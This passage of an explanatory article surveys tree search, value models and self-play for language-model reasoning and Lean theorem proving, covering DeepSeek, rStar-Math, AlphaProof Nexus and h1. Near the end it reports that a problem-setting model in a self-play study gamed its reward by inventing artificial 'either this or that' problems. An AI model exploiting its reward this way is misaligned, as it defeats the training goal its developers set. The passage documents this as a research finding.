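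One obstacle DeepSeek met in applying tree search to a language model was the number of possible moves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, far more than there are lines of play in Go. DeepSeek limited how many continuations each point in the tree could have, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions.

The raw count overstates the difficulty, because nearly all those strings are nonsense and a good policy would give them almost no probability. A harder problem is that two sentences can express the same step in entirely different words, so a search may use up its simulations on paraphrases. In formal proofs, Aristotle addresses this by sampling a limited number of whole tactics for each goal, running them in Lean, and merging those that lead to the same state. Nobody has an equally exact test for whether two English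 sentences express the same step.

The other reason was that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model fine-grained enough to improve over repeated rounds. A half-finished argument is harder to label than a position in a board game, because a wrong step can still lead to a correct answer and a mistake much later can ruin a good start. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also mentions that models trained to verify reasoning often overfit and take a lot of computation. Search can make these models' errors worse, as it can in board games.

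DeepSeek got better results without tree search. It rewarded its R1-Zero model mainly for correct final answers, and the share of problems the model solved on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The same month, Guan and colleagues at Microsoft published rStar-Math, in which tree search succeeded. Each step of a solution included Python code, and the search discarded steps whose code failed to run. They trained a model to prefer steps that usually led to correct answers over steps that usually didn't, instead of giving every step an exact score. After four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers, the score of a model with 7 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark had risen from 58.8% to 90.0%.

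These two reports conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek acknowledged that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists, but had trouble using it to improve the model over repeated rounds. rStar-Math achieved repeated improvement in a narrower setting, with small models, executable steps and checkable answers, and it used a much larger model to produce the first round of solutions. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that tree search works under the listed conditions than that it works for reasoning in general.

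A reasoning model can also try out alternatives in its written reasoning, without a separate program to organise them. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how well models do this on life-and-death problems in Go, which ask whether a group of stones can survive. They converted each model's reasoning into a tree and measured how much of it went into the correct first move. Most models organised their effort more like a tree search without a neural network than like KataGo. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right move in 80% of easy problems when given four options, but in only 19% of hard problems when given none.

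The comparison may be unfair to some models, since several companies publish only summaries of their models' reasoning, and language models have had far less training in Go than KataGo. The models compared also date from 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Still, a model can write at length about alternatives without focusing on the promising ones.

### Theorem provers in 2026

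AlphaProof's successor at Google DeepMind relies much less on searching individual proof steps. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe AlphaProof Nexus, which solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In its full version, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and revises drafts of a Lean proof and can ask AlphaProof to fill the gaps. A smaller language model ranks the drafts, and the program chooses the next one to revise by the score

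q + 0.2 · √(Σv) / (1 + v),

where q is the draft's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the program has already chosen it, and Σv is the total for all the leading drafts. This is AlphaGo Zero's selection formula without the prior. It now chooses between whole drafts, however, and the program never builds a tree of single steps except inside AlphaProof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested a basic version without the extra parts, in which Gemini writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It also solved all nine problems. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but about twice as expensive on the other four that they compared in detail. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of the nine. The test included only problems that the full version had solved, so it can't show whether the basic version would have solved any that the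 full one missed.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) went further with a simple loop of this kind. Its program gives a language model tools for editing and checking Lean files, imposes no plan or search, and keeps it working until the proof passes or the budget runs out. On five of the Erdős problems, with the same Gemini model, one long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full AlphaProof Nexus. The full version kept its advantage on a sixth problem, where all sixteen of h1's attempts failed.

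Results also depend heavily on how well the simple loop is built. With the same model and budget, h1 solved 69 of 100 university competition problems, while an older loop that rewrote the whole proof after each round solved 18. Comparing tree search with a poorly built simple loop could therefore make tree search look necessary when it isn't.

In *Eureka* (2026), an openly available DeepSeek model with no special training revises its proofs using feedback from the proof checker Lean. It proves 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses a deliberately simple loop to work on conjectures about number sequences. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to use its tools during training and solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam.

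Some systems still use explicit search, but in a different form. *LEVER* (2026) searches a graph of goals in which each move is a whole conversation between a language model and Lean that ends in a complete proof or a set of smaller goals. These larger moves make the graph far smaller, but the system still has to estimate which goals are promising. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's share of accepted proofs on research problems in theoretical computer science rose from 15.1% to 18.3% when the model first divided each proof into intermediate claims. The paper suggests that the model's scores for subproblems may have been too unreliable to guide a search well, which was also DeepSeek's second obstacle.

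None of this shows how the underlying language models became so capable. Moalla and colleagues call most frontier models "black boxes", and the companies that make them generally don't disclose whether tree search or self-play produced any of the training data. Moalla and colleagues also report that OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, using some 10,000 agents that exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. This account doesn't cover how OpenAI trained the agents, so the result isn't evidence for or against AlphaZero's loop.

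### Self-play without a tree

One published method keeps the self-play and drops the search. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a language model invents Lean problems related to those that another copy can't yet solve. The solver writes each proof in one go, and Lean checks it. The setter earns nothing for a problem that the solver never solves or finds too easy. Otherwise its reward is

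(1 - s) · ρ,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed and ρ is a score from a third copy, the guide, for how relevant and clearly stated the problem is.

Without the guide, the setter learned to exploit its reward. More than 80% of the problems it invented ended in long, artificial "either this or that" conclusions, which were hard enough to earn points but taught the solver nothing useful. Go is less vulnerable to this because a player can only make the game harder for the opponent by playing well enough to win.

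After 200 rounds on about 3,300 problems, the model, with 7 billion parameters, had solved more of them than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. The small model had trained on those problems and made millions of attempts, so this result doesn't show that it is the better prover in general. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer comparison, and Bailey and colleagues estimate from the training curves that self-play would eventually solve 7% more problems than it would.
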